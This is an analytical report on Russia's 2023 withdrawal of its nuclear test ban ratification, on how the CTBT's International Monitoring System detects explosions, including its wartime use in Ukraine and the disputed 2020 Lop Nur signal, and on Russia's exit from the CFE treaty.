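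Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the CTBT, and the UN Security Council endorsed that view in Resolution 2310, according to *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* (Koplow, 2023). A Russian or American test would therefore breach international law even though the treaty is not in force. Either state could end this obligation before testing by announcing that it will never ratify, as the United States did with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

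A state that has ratified a treaty has the same duty, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Russia, 23 years after ratifying, could perhaps have argued that the delay had released it from the duty. It did not make that argument, and by withdrawing its ratification it became bound by the duty as it applies to signatories, which has no exception for delay.

### From Putin's remark to the law

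In February 2023 Putin said that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. On 5 October, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual forum in Sochi, he said specialists were arguing that Russia needed to test the warheads of its new weapons. He was "not ready to say" whether they were right. He also suggested that the Duma, the lower house of parliament, could revoke Russia's ratification of the test ban treaty to mirror the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

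Four days later the Duma's international affairs committee was told to take the matter up with the Foreign Ministry and report by 18 October, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Advancing the CTBT and Defending the De Facto Nuclear Test Moratorium* (2023). The Duma passed the bill's first reading by 412 votes to none on 17 October, a day before that deadline, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Revoke Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023). It passed the second and third readings by 415 to none the next day, according to VOA (2023). The upper house followed by 156 to none on 25 October, and Putin signed the law on 2 November (Kuramitsu, *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2023), four weeks after the process began.

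Lavrov wrote to the UN secretary-general on the day Putin signed. The United Nations' notice to the other signatories, *Russian Federation* (2023), gives 3 November as the date of withdrawal. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had already called the Duma's vote "very disappointing and deeply regrettable". The State Department said the United States would continue the moratorium on nuclear test explosions it had observed since 1992.

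### What the law removed and what it kept

Russia's Law No. 72-FZ of 27 May 2000 ratified the treaty and set out how Russia would cooperate with the CTBTO and its International Monitoring System (IMS). According to the campaign group ICAN, the 2023 law repealed only Article 1, which contained the ratification, and left the provisions on cooperation in place. Russian agencies therefore kept their domestic legal basis for running the stations and sending the data to Vienna.

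Lavrov's letter confirmed that Russia remained a signatory and would keep taking part in the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission. This answered Koplow's question of whether other states might take the withdrawal as a sign that Russia never meant to ratify again, which would have ended its duty not to test. Koplow thought that interpretation unlikely, because Putin had said he wanted parity with the United States, which is also a signatory.

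Russia could not use the CTBT's withdrawal clause, which has no effect until the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention does not provide for cancelling a ratification either. The UN has occasionally allowed states to do so with other treaties, but none had cancelled a ratification of the CTBT before Russia.

| | Before November 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | In place since 1996 | In place |
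| Ratification | In place since 2000 | Withdrawn |
| Duty not to test | Lapses if entry into force is "unduly delayed" | Lapses if Russia makes clear that it will not join |
| Voluntary moratorium | Holds unless the United States tests first | Same |
| Monitoring stations | Russia hosts them and shares the data | Same |
| Key ratifications missing | Eight | Nine |

### Why Russia did it

Russia's official reason was parity with the United States. The Kremlin's (2023) summary of the law said that the United States had taken "the most destructive approach" of all the states that had not ratified, and called the resulting imbalance of obligations "unacceptable in the current international situation". Russia's actions fit this explanation, because it copied the American position and went no further. In an NPR report republished by Connecticut Public as *Russia is scrapping its ratification of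 a key nuclear test ban*, Andrey Baklitskiy of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed to a recent tendency for Russia to want everything the United States has.

Parity with the United States does not explain why Russia acted in 2023. Russia had tolerated the imbalance for 23 years, and the Biden administration supported the treaty. China had not ratified it either, and Starchak notes that Russia did not criticise China, even though China had shown no interest in a Russian idea for mutual openness at test sites. The imbalance was also slight, since states that have only signed the treaty have almost the same obligations as those that have ratified it.

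The war explains the timing better. Richard describes the withdrawal as part of a wider campaign to frighten Western governments out of supporting Ukraine. During the same weeks, Putin announced a successful test of the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, and Russian state television reported a rehearsal of a massive nuclear strike. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute, also thought Russia was "raising the nuclear temperature", hoping Washington would reduce its support.

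Starchak goes further and suggests that Moscow was using the treaty as leverage to win concessions on Ukraine. In September 2023 the United States invited Russia and China to observe its subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Ryabkov replied that Russia had no plans to discuss arms control with Washington. His refusal shows that the war had damaged cooperation on testing, but it is weak evidence of bargaining. Russia did not offer to restore its ratification if American policy on Ukraine changed, whereas it had named conditions for returning to New START.

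Other observers feared that Russia was clearing the way for a nuclear test. Satellite images showed new buildings and repaired tunnels at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who is close to Putin and heads the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear laboratory, was calling for a test. *Another blow to arms control*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, pointed out that Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces before leaving it. Lewis put the odds of a Russian test after the Arctic winter at "probably 50/50".

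Baklitskiy was more doubtful, because he expected a Russia intent on testing to have left the treaty completely. His UNIDIR colleague Pavel Podvig made the same point in the Moscow Times article *Why Russia Deratifying Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Doesn’t Mean Imminent Disaster*. Their argument holds for the autumn of 2023 but is little guide to later years, since Russia could renounce its signature by sending one more letter shortly before a test. The physical evidence was also ambiguous. The head of the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group that examined the images, saw nothing near the tunnels beyond Russia's continuing subcritical programme, and China and the United States were also building at their own sites.

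Russia also had a military reason to preserve the ban. Starchak argues that Russia had nearly finished modernising its nuclear forces, so the ban would make it harder for rivals to catch up. Putin's specialists evidently took a different view of the new warheads, but he did not adopt it.

Of the three explanations, preparation for a test has the least support. Parity best explains the form of the withdrawal, and the war best explains its date. Putin could easily have had both in mind. He may also have welcomed a step that would make a later test slightly easier politically, but there is no public evidence that he had decided to conduct one.

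### The moratorium since 2023

The de facto ban on testing now rests on national promises not to test and the signatories' duty under Article 18. According to Richard, the scope of each country's moratorium has never been publicly defined. The United States understands its own to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, a standard known as "zero yield". Daryl Kimball maintains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five recognised nuclear powers understand the treaty itself to ban such explosions.

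At the end of October 2025 Trump threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions, but his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve any. On 5 November, just after his defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended starting preparations at Novaya Zemlya at once, Putin ordered his ministries and security services to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Putin repeated that Russia would keep its moratorium unless others broke theirs.

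In February 2026 two senior State Department officials accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. The CTBTO replied that the seismic signals in question were too small for it to determine their cause. Washington has also newly accused Russia of very low-yield testing. Nobody has independently confirmed either accusation, according to Kimball.

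These accusations matter because the Russian and American positions now both depend on what other countries do. Russia has promised to respond if the United States tests. Trump wants to match countries that his own officials say are already testing, so he could claim at any time that this condition is met. The treaty's on-site inspections might settle such a dispute, but they are not yet available. Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. He also expects that Trump would face substantial opposition from Congress and the public if he tried to test, and that other countries would test if the United States did.

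Moscow has kept to the same position through 2026. On 24 September, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, its Foreign Ministry said that Russia was still observing the moratorium and warned that American preparations to test directly threatened Russia (Sputnik Brasil, *Rússia alerta para preparativos dos EUA para retomar testes nucleares*, 2026). In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. He thought that responsible nuclear powers could prevent it, and denied that the United States had any proof against Russia or China. Floyd told the same newspaper that he was worried by talk of a return to testing, and confirmed that Russian experts were taking part in the CTBTO's inspection exercise in Namibia that month.

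### Whether anyone has tested

No country is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between Russia's de-ratification and late November 2026. The last confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017, and North Korea is the only state that has tested this century (RFE/RL, 2023). Kimball said on 9 October 2026 that no state was openly violating the treaty. In November, Ulyanov and Floyd both spoke of renewed testing only as a possibility.

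Very small secret tests are harder to rule out, and the United States suspected Russia of conducting them long before the dispute over ratification. A congressional commission concluded in 2009 that Russia was "apparently" conducting low-yield tests, and the State Department judged in 2019 that Russia had probably conducted "nuclear weapons-related tests" at some point between 1995 and 2018. The department was less definite in its 2020 report, which acknowledged that the United States did not know how many self-sustaining nuclear experiments Russia had conducted in 2019, "if any". Its 2022 and 2023 reports repeated general concerns about secrecy at Novaya Zemlya but recorded no new developments.

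Richard thinks Russia has probably broken the zero-yield standard for years, so he dismisses its complaint about unequal obligations. The published record supports suspicion more than his conclusion, because the department has not released the evidence behind its judgement and "nuclear weapons-related tests" is a vague phrase. The specific dates in the American accusations, up to 2019 for Russia and 2020 for China, fall before November 2023, so they don't show that de-ratification led anyone to start testing.

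## The test ban monitoring network during the war

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in November 2023, but its monitoring stations kept sending data to Vienna. The stations belong to the International Monitoring System (IMS), which the CTBTO has been building since the late 1990s. Ukraine also hosts a station, about 100 km north-west of Kyiv, and scientists in Norway used its data in 2022 to locate explosions in the war almost as they happened.

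### How the network detects an explosion

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). It uses four technologies because explosions underground, under water and in the air leave different traces.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it records | Main use |
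|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | Vibrations in the ground, sent continuously | Detecting underground explosions |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | Vibrations in the ground, sent when Vienna asks | Refining an event's location and size |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans | Detecting underwater explosions |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Detecting explosions in the atmosphere |
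| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air, and at some stations gases | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |

Agencies in the host countries run most of the stations, which must be online at least 98 per cent of the time. The stations send their data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the centre processes seismic signals. Software compares the strength of the vibrations over a short period with their average over a longer one, and flags the arrival of a possible wave when the ratio suddenly rises. It then searches for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts check the software's list of events and add any it missed. About 60 per cent of the events in their final bulletin come from the automatic list.

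Many seismic stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings makes a weak signal stand out from the background. In theory, the improvement is the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 could detect a signal a quarter as strong as a single sensor could, although the real gain is smaller. The order in which a wave reaches the sensors also shows its direction.

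Signatories can obtain both the recordings and the bulletins, even if they have not ratified the treaty. Russian, American and Chinese scientists can therefore examine the same data and do not have to accept the conclusions of the analysts in Vienna.

Seismic data can often distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. An earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves because rock slides along a fault. But chemical and nuclear explosions of the same size can look alike on a seismometer. Radioactive particles or gases can show that an explosion was nuclear, but an underground test may release too little of them for distant stations to detect.

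### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its body-wave magnitude (m_b), which measures the waves that pass through the Earth's interior. Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, use a formula that earlier researchers derived for Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site:

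m_b = 0.75 log₁₀ Y + 4.25

Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is 0, so the magnitude is 4.25. For 0.1 kilotons the logarithm is −1, so the magnitude is 4.25 − 0.75 = 3.5.

The relationship between an underground explosion's seismic magnitude (m_b) and its yield (Y) varies with the rock and how it transmits seismic waves. For part of the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) gives m_b = 4.55 + log₁₀ Y.

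| Yield | Magnitude, Novaya Zemlya formula | Magnitude, Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| 0.5 kilotons | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 kilotons | 3.50 | 3.55 |
| 0.01 kilotons (10 tonnes) | 2.75 | 2.55 |

A magnitude of 4.25 would therefore mean a yield of 1 kiloton at one site and half a kiloton at the other. The results for the smallest yields are rough, because most Soviet tests were much larger. Both formulas also assume the explosive was packed tightly into the rock, so they would underestimate the yield of a bomb set off in a large cavity.

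In a statement of 6 February 2026, Floyd said the IMS can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO 2026). The IMS detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Kitov's analysis of the Vienna bulletin for western China and neighbouring areas gives a similar threshold. He estimates that the bulletin is nearly complete down to magnitude 4.0 and misses a growing share of events as magnitude falls below that.

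### The network's record since 2022

In June 2022, four months into the full-scale war, Floyd assured member states that the network was ready to detect any nuclear test (CTBTO, 2022). Russia was still building its share of the network. On 14 December 2023, six weeks after Putin signed the de-ratification law, the CTBTO announced that Russia had completed its 32 facilities, including one laboratory. The last was a station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk on the Pacific coast.

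The war did not cause the main delays in building the station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk. According to the CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*, work stopped in September 2021 over a permit to clear trees, resumed in May 2023, and stopped again while workers transplanted protected lilies. The CTBTO built the station with the Russian Defence Ministry's Special Monitoring Service. The Canadian company Nanometrics supplied a seismometer, although Canada had by then closed its airspace to Russian aircraft.

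The installation was finished in August 2023, before Putin first suggested revoking the ratification, so the December announcement is weaker evidence of Russian commitment than it might seem. But Russia did not abandon the station after the law passed. In November the Defence Ministry said it would complete the Russian segment by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Russia completes its segment of global system to detect nuclear tests* (2023).

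A year later, Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit* (2024) reported Floyd as saying that 32 Russian stations were providing data to the CTBTO and other countries. In February 2026 the CTBTO counted 307 certified facilities of the planned 337. On 5 October 2026 it certified the last American station, an infrasound array at Palmer Station in Antarctica that had been sending data since March. The United States and Russia, which carried out most of the world's nuclear tests, have now both finished their parts of the network, although neither has a ratification of the test ban treaty in force.

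A certified station meets the technical standard but may not have sent data without interruption. These public figures support the claim that the network kept working, but they do not rule out short gaps at individual stations.

### Ukraine's station at Malin

Ukraine's station near Malin (Malyn) is one of the network's primary seismic stations. Ukrainian specialists run its 24 seismometers, which are spread over about 27 km. Russian troops reached the surrounding region in the first weeks of the invasion, and some of the heaviest fighting took place north-east of the town. The station kept recording, and its data went to Vienna and from there to Norway.

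Dando and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, used these data to locate individual explosions. The array's designers had meant it to detect nuclear tests more than 3,300 km away, and the usual method treats a wave from such a distance as a straight front crossing all the sensors. That does not work for a nearby explosion, whose waves spread out in circles. The team therefore treated each seismometer as a separate station:

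1. The software measured how strongly the vibrations at each sensor over 0.3 seconds stood out from those over 3 seconds.
2. It divided northern Ukraine into a grid of points 1 km apart and calculated how long compressional and shear waves would take to travel from each point to each sensor.
3. For each point, it shifted the recordings by those travel times and added them together. At the true place and time of an explosion, the peaks lined up and gave a large total.
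4. If the total passed a threshold, the software recorded an explosion and estimated its magnitude.

The team set the threshold low, so the software missed few explosions but raised many false alarms. On 7 March 2022, the busiest day, it found 94.6 per cent of the explosions that analysts could identify by hand, but 58 per cent of its detections were false. On other days, repeated blasts, probably from mines in Belarus, caused many of the errors. The team discarded detections that the software placed in Belarus or within the array and then checked the rest by eye.

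The method found 1,282 explosions between 24 February and 3 November 2022, in an area of about 300 by 222 km that covered parts of the Kyiv, Zhytomyr and Chernihiv provinces. From 1 January until the invasion, it had found only 53, all in daytime and linked to mines and quarries. It found an average of 29 a day between the invasion and the end of March, and two on 1 April, the day before reports of the Russian withdrawal from the Kyiv region.

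The best check on the method was the missile attack on the railway station in Malin on 20 May. The software detected three explosions within 24 seconds, almost four hours before the town's mayor announced the attack. Its automatic location was 1.4 km from the crater, and analysts later reduced the error to within 100 metres. The team also compared its results with attacks reported in the media, and found that the seismic count for February and March was higher than the media count on every day except 25 to 27 February.

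The total is an approximate count of attacks, because some mining resumed after the Russian withdrawal and the array could miss small explosions in places such as Chernihiv, about 170 km away. The array was also of little use for monitoring the fighting in eastern and southern Ukraine. Estimates of explosive power were less certain than locations. The team put the largest military explosion, an air strike on Chernihiv on 10 March, at between 352 and 3,083 kg of explosive. The lower figure came from the Novaya Zemlya formula.

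The study shows that the station and its connection to Vienna kept working for at least the first eight months of the war. The connection had been a weak point before, and *Upgrade and recapitalization of seismic station AKASG*, by Hurynchuk, Jusko and Bazarragchaa, identifies the radio links as the station's main source of missing data between 2003 and 2010. Neither the CTBTO nor Ukraine appears to have published a detailed account of what has happened to the Malin station since November 2022.

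The Norwegian team suggests that such data could help identify breaches of international law. A government at war could also have a reason to turn off its stations, because the data it shares to verify a test ban might help others track its military operations. Distance limits this risk, since only sensors near the fighting can detect ordinary artillery and missile strikes.

### The Russian stations that went silent in 2019

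Russia had already stopped sending some of its monitoring data once, more than two years before the invasion. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa military test site in northern Russia killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), the explosion happened while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik that Russia had been testing. Radiation rose in a nearby city, and seismometers in Norway detected the blast.

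Over the following days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. The Moscow Times reported that the two nearest to the site went offline two days after the explosion, just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation posted by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO. The CTBTO first named four stations that had stopped transmitting, then announced that a fifth, at Peleduy in Siberia, had resumed work. At least five of Russia's seven operating radionuclide stations had therefore gone offline.

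Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Zerbo praised the station operators' cooperation and said that the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were sending their missing data. The same day, Ryabkov said that Russia sent radionuclide data voluntarily and that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO.

Bilibino is in the far east of Russia, thousands of kilometres from Nyonoksa, so a data outage there would have hidden little about the accident. The outage is consistent with either a general network fault or an order to stop transmissions across the country. The timing at the two nearest stations makes deliberate interference more likely, although there is no public proof. Russia had a clear motive to interfere, because the mixture of radioactive substances in the air could have revealed details of the missile's reactor. Norwegian stations detected a rise in iodine-131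 but no other fission products, which was not enough to establish what had happened.

Ryabkov was probably right about the law. The treaty requires states to send data only once it enters into force, and until then they run their stations under provisional arrangements. Russia could still make the same argument after the invasion, and it continued to fly the Burevestnik, announcing successful tests in 2023 and 2025.

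### Why the stations kept working

The network needs few foreign visitors in Russia because Russian staff operate the stations there, which transmit their data automatically. Foreign engineers help to build and repair the equipment, but day-to-day monitoring does not depend on their travel. The travel problems that Russia cited when it refused New START inspections in August 2022 therefore had little effect on the IMS.

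Russia also could not withhold its data from the United States alone. The stations' data goes through Vienna to the other signatories, so switching them off would also have affected countries that had stayed neutral over Ukraine. In return for its data, Russia receives recordings from stations in the United States and elsewhere. These are useful to Russia because it has promised not to test unless the United States does so first.

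Cutting off the stations would have saved Russia little money. The CTBTO, which its member states fund jointly, pays to build and run most types of station, although the hosts of auxiliary seismic stations pay most of the running costs. The data have other uses, including earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings, which matter to Russia's Pacific coast.

Secrecy probably mattered most to the Russian military. A seismometer on Sakhalin does not show how many warheads a missile carries or where mobile launchers are hidden. The 2019 accident was an exception because air samples could have exposed a secret weapon, and the data stopped then.

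Withholding data from its monitoring stations would also have drawn suspicion to Russia without concealing a large test. Stations outside Russia would still record a sizeable test at Novaya Zemlya, just as Norwegian instruments recorded the much smaller explosion at Nyonoksa.

No country is known to have tested a nuclear weapon during the war, so Russia has not had to choose between sharing recordings of its own test and turning off its stations. Cooperation since 2022 is good evidence that the network can survive a political crisis, but weaker evidence that a state would keep transmitting data after conducting a test itself.

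### The disputed signal of 22 June 2020

In February 2026, the American accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020 drew public attention to the network's limits. Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles (720 km) away at Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. ThePrint reported that the station, PS23, belongs to the IMS. China denied the accusation.

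Floyd initially said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a second statement, published on 17 February (CTBTO, 2026), he said it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne threshold. The statements are compatible, since the network can record a signal that is too weak to classify.

Floyd's account differs from Yeaw's on the number of events and their location. The two locations Floyd gave are about 59 km apart, and the Arms Control Association puts both more than 100 km from the former test site. Location estimates from such faint signals can be far off, so the difference does not disprove the American account. But the published coordinates do not support the claim that the event took place at the test site.

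The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that NORSAR found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. NORSAR noted that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. allegation.

The signal does not give a reliable yield either. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to 10 tonnes of TNT by the Novaya Zemlya formula and to about 16 tonnes by the Semipalatinsk formula. American officials say that China hid a larger explosion by decoupling it in a large cavity. The greatest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made the yield appear 70 times smaller. The same reduction here would imply a real yield of 700 to 1,100 tonnes. Kitov cites experiments with chemical explosives in tunnel-like cavities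 that reduced the signal by a factor of only five to ten. A tenfold reduction in apparent yield would imply 100 to 160 tonnes. The recording is therefore consistent with a small industrial blast or, if a cavity muffled the signal enough, a nuclear test of about a kiloton.

Decoupling also has risks for a state that wants to hide a test. Kitov calculates that a 1-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Vaporised material might escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, but a thick layer of salt could contain it.

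Kitov also reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020. His software searched for weak signals that resembled those of past events in the same places, which can detect signals about ten times smaller than the standard method can. It found 30 events around Lop Nur in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, mostly in places with a history of activity, which suggests mining. Analysts had not yet reviewed these detections. Kitov worked from news reports that gave only the date, so he did not test the 9:18 signals specifically. But his results show that small events are common in the region, so a weak signal on a given day is not suspicious in itself.

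The German research institute SWP takes the allegation more seriously than the seismic evidence alone justifies. Its paper *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* accepts that the recordings are inconclusive, but argues that China has offered no convincing explanation and has ignored calls for greater openness. China's silence is a reason to ask for access to the site, but it is weak evidence of a test because China is secretive about its nuclear forces in general.

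On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to identify such explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the allegations against China. Better reference data could show whether the 2020 recording resembles a decoupled explosion, but not whether the explosive was nuclear.

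On-site inspectors might be able to do so by looking for radioactive gases, disturbed ground and aftershocks. The CTBTO rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). One group played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state and the governments requesting the inspection, Floyd told Kommersant. In a real inspection, a member state would have to request it and the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve it, and neither can happen until the treaty enters into force.

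Even if that happened soon, an inspection might not settle the 2020 case. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 km in any direction, so a single area could not include both locations Floyd gave. Much of the evidence would also have disappeared. Xenon-133, one of the gases inspectors would look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days.

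## Russia's exit from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 7 November 2023, five days after Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban. Russia's monitoring stations for the test ban were still sending data to Vienna, but it had stopped sending data and admitting inspectors under the CFE in December 2007, more than 14 years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

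### Limits on five kinds of weapon

The CFE treaty capped the heavy weapons needed to seize territory because its members wanted to make it impossible for either Cold War alliance to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe. It gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings and allowed no single country more than about a third of the combined total, according to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

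| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The limit for one country mainly affected the Soviet Union, which owned most of the Warsaw Pact's weapons.

The treaty also restricted where the weapons could be. In a central zone from the Low Countries to Poland and Hungary, each alliance could keep 7,500 tanks in active units. A separate limit of 4,700 tanks applied to the northern and southern flanks, which included the Soviet military districts of Leningrad and the North Caucasus. Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery above the limits for active units had to go into fenced storage sites with no more than three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before taking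 out more than a few of them, so it could not use them in an attack without giving weeks of warning or breaking the treaty.

Members had 40 months to get rid of their surplus weapons by destroying them, converting them to civilian use, putting them on display or using them for target practice. The treaty helped eliminate more than 72,000 weapons, according to *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (2025) by Simonet, who worked on the treaty as an adviser to the French delegation at the OSCE.

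Many Soviet weapons escaped the cuts because the treaty did not apply east of the Urals. An American participant recalled in *CFE Will It Remain a Cornerstone of European Security* (American Diplomacy, 2007) that the list the Soviet delegation handed over on the eve of signing was tens of thousands of weapons short. This was partly because Moscow had spent months moving some 57,000 weapons out of the treaty's area.

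### Annual data and inspections at 36 hours' notice

Every 15 December, each member sent all the others a list of its forces in the treaty area. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, the list gave the location of each unit, down to separately based battalions and squadrons, and the number and type of its weapons. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more during the year, the state had five days to report it.

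Inspectors then checked the lists on the ground. The *Protocol on Inspection* allowed teams of up to nine people, who had to give at least 36 hours' notice of their arrival but did not have to name the site in that notice. The host could issue visas within an hour of the team's landing, and inspectors could travel on commercial flights. At the site they could ask to fly over it in one of the host's helicopters. The escorts could keep them out of rooms whose only doors were two metres wide or less, too narrow for a tank.

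The treaty required each state to accept inspections of 15 per cent of its declared units and sites every year. At that rate, inspectors choosing at random would have reached any given unit about once every seven years. Simonet counts more than 5,500 inspections over the treaty's first 20 years, compared with 328 under New START, which had two members instead of 30.

The system was weaker at finding weapons that a state had not declared. Inspectors could ask to search any area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*. Naval infantry weapons counted towards the limits, but naval infantry units were exempt from the routine inspections that a host could not refuse.

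### The adapted treaty

The treaty's two groups of states soon stopped matching the actual alliances. The treaty defined the groups by who had signed the old alliance treaties, so they stayed the same after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted in the same group as Russia's.

In November 1999 the 30 members met in Istanbul and signed an adapted treaty, which replaced the group ceilings with national ones and could take effect only if all of them ratified it. At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and the NATO members refused to ratify until it did. *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* (Boese, 2008) reports that only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia had completed ratification by spring 2008, and that Ukraine was one formal step short. By then about 200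 Russian troops remained in Georgia and 1,200 in Moldova, all in separatist regions.

The delay put Russia at a disadvantage because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO in 2004. None of them belonged to the CFE, and the original treaty had no procedure for admitting them. NATO could therefore have stationed forces in the Baltic states, next to Russia, without breaching any CFE limit on that territory. All four had said they would join the adapted treaty once it was in force.

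### Russia's suspension in December 2007

Russia suspended the treaty on 12 December 2007, three days before the next annual data was due. In a statement in the OSCE's *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2007), Russia said that it would stop sending information and would neither receive nor carry out inspections. It also said that the limits on its weapons no longer bound it, although it did not plan a massive build-up. Russia renounced the CFE's limits and verification on the same day, whereas in 2023 it promised to keep New START's limits.

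Russia described the suspension as a way to force changes to the treaty. It wanted the adapted version to enter into force and the Baltic states and Slovenia to join it. It also wanted compensation for NATO's expansion and an end to the flank limits on Russian territory. NATO offered a compromise under which its members would begin ratifying the adapted version while Russia resumed its troop withdrawals.

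NATO objected that the treaty did not provide for suspension. Russia argued that its right to withdraw included a right to take lesser steps. Early in 2008 several NATO members tested Russia's position by requesting inspections, and Russia refused them all. That August Russia went to war with Georgia, then recognised the separatist regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and stationed troops there without Georgia's consent. This made the troop withdrawal NATO was asking for much less likely.

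The NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four years. In November 2011 the State Department's spokeswoman, Victoria Nuland, announced that the United States would no longer accept Russian inspections of its bases or give Russia its annual data, and NATO allies followed. The United States responded much faster under New START, but Russia did not resume sending data in either case.

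Russia stopped attending the treaty's Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, and Belarus then began to represent Russian interests. World Politics Review's *After Russia’s Exit, Time for West to Close the Book* judged the effects of Russia's withdrawal from the group to be mostly symbolic. NATO members continued to carry out the treaty towards the other parties, including Belarus, according to Arms Control Today's *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty*. Since members sent their data to every party they still recognised, Belarus could have passed it to Moscow, though there is no public evidence that it did.

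### Formal exit in 2023

The Duma voted unanimously in May 2023 to leave the treaty. The Kremlin called Putin's signature a formality because the treaty was "already dead" (The Moscow Times, 2023). Russia gave notice on 9 June, according to a November statement by Norway's ambassador (Karlsen, 2023, *Statement on the Norwegian suspension of the CFE treaty*). The treaty required 150 days' notice, and Russia's membership ended 151 days after Russia gave it.

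| Part of the treaty | Russia stopped | The United States stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Annual data | December 2007 | November 2011 towards Russia, December 2023 towards all parties |
| Accepting inspections | December 2007 | November 2011 towards Russia, December 2023 towards all parties |
| Limits on weapons | December 2007 | December 2023 |
| Membership | November 2023 | Suspended its obligations without withdrawing |

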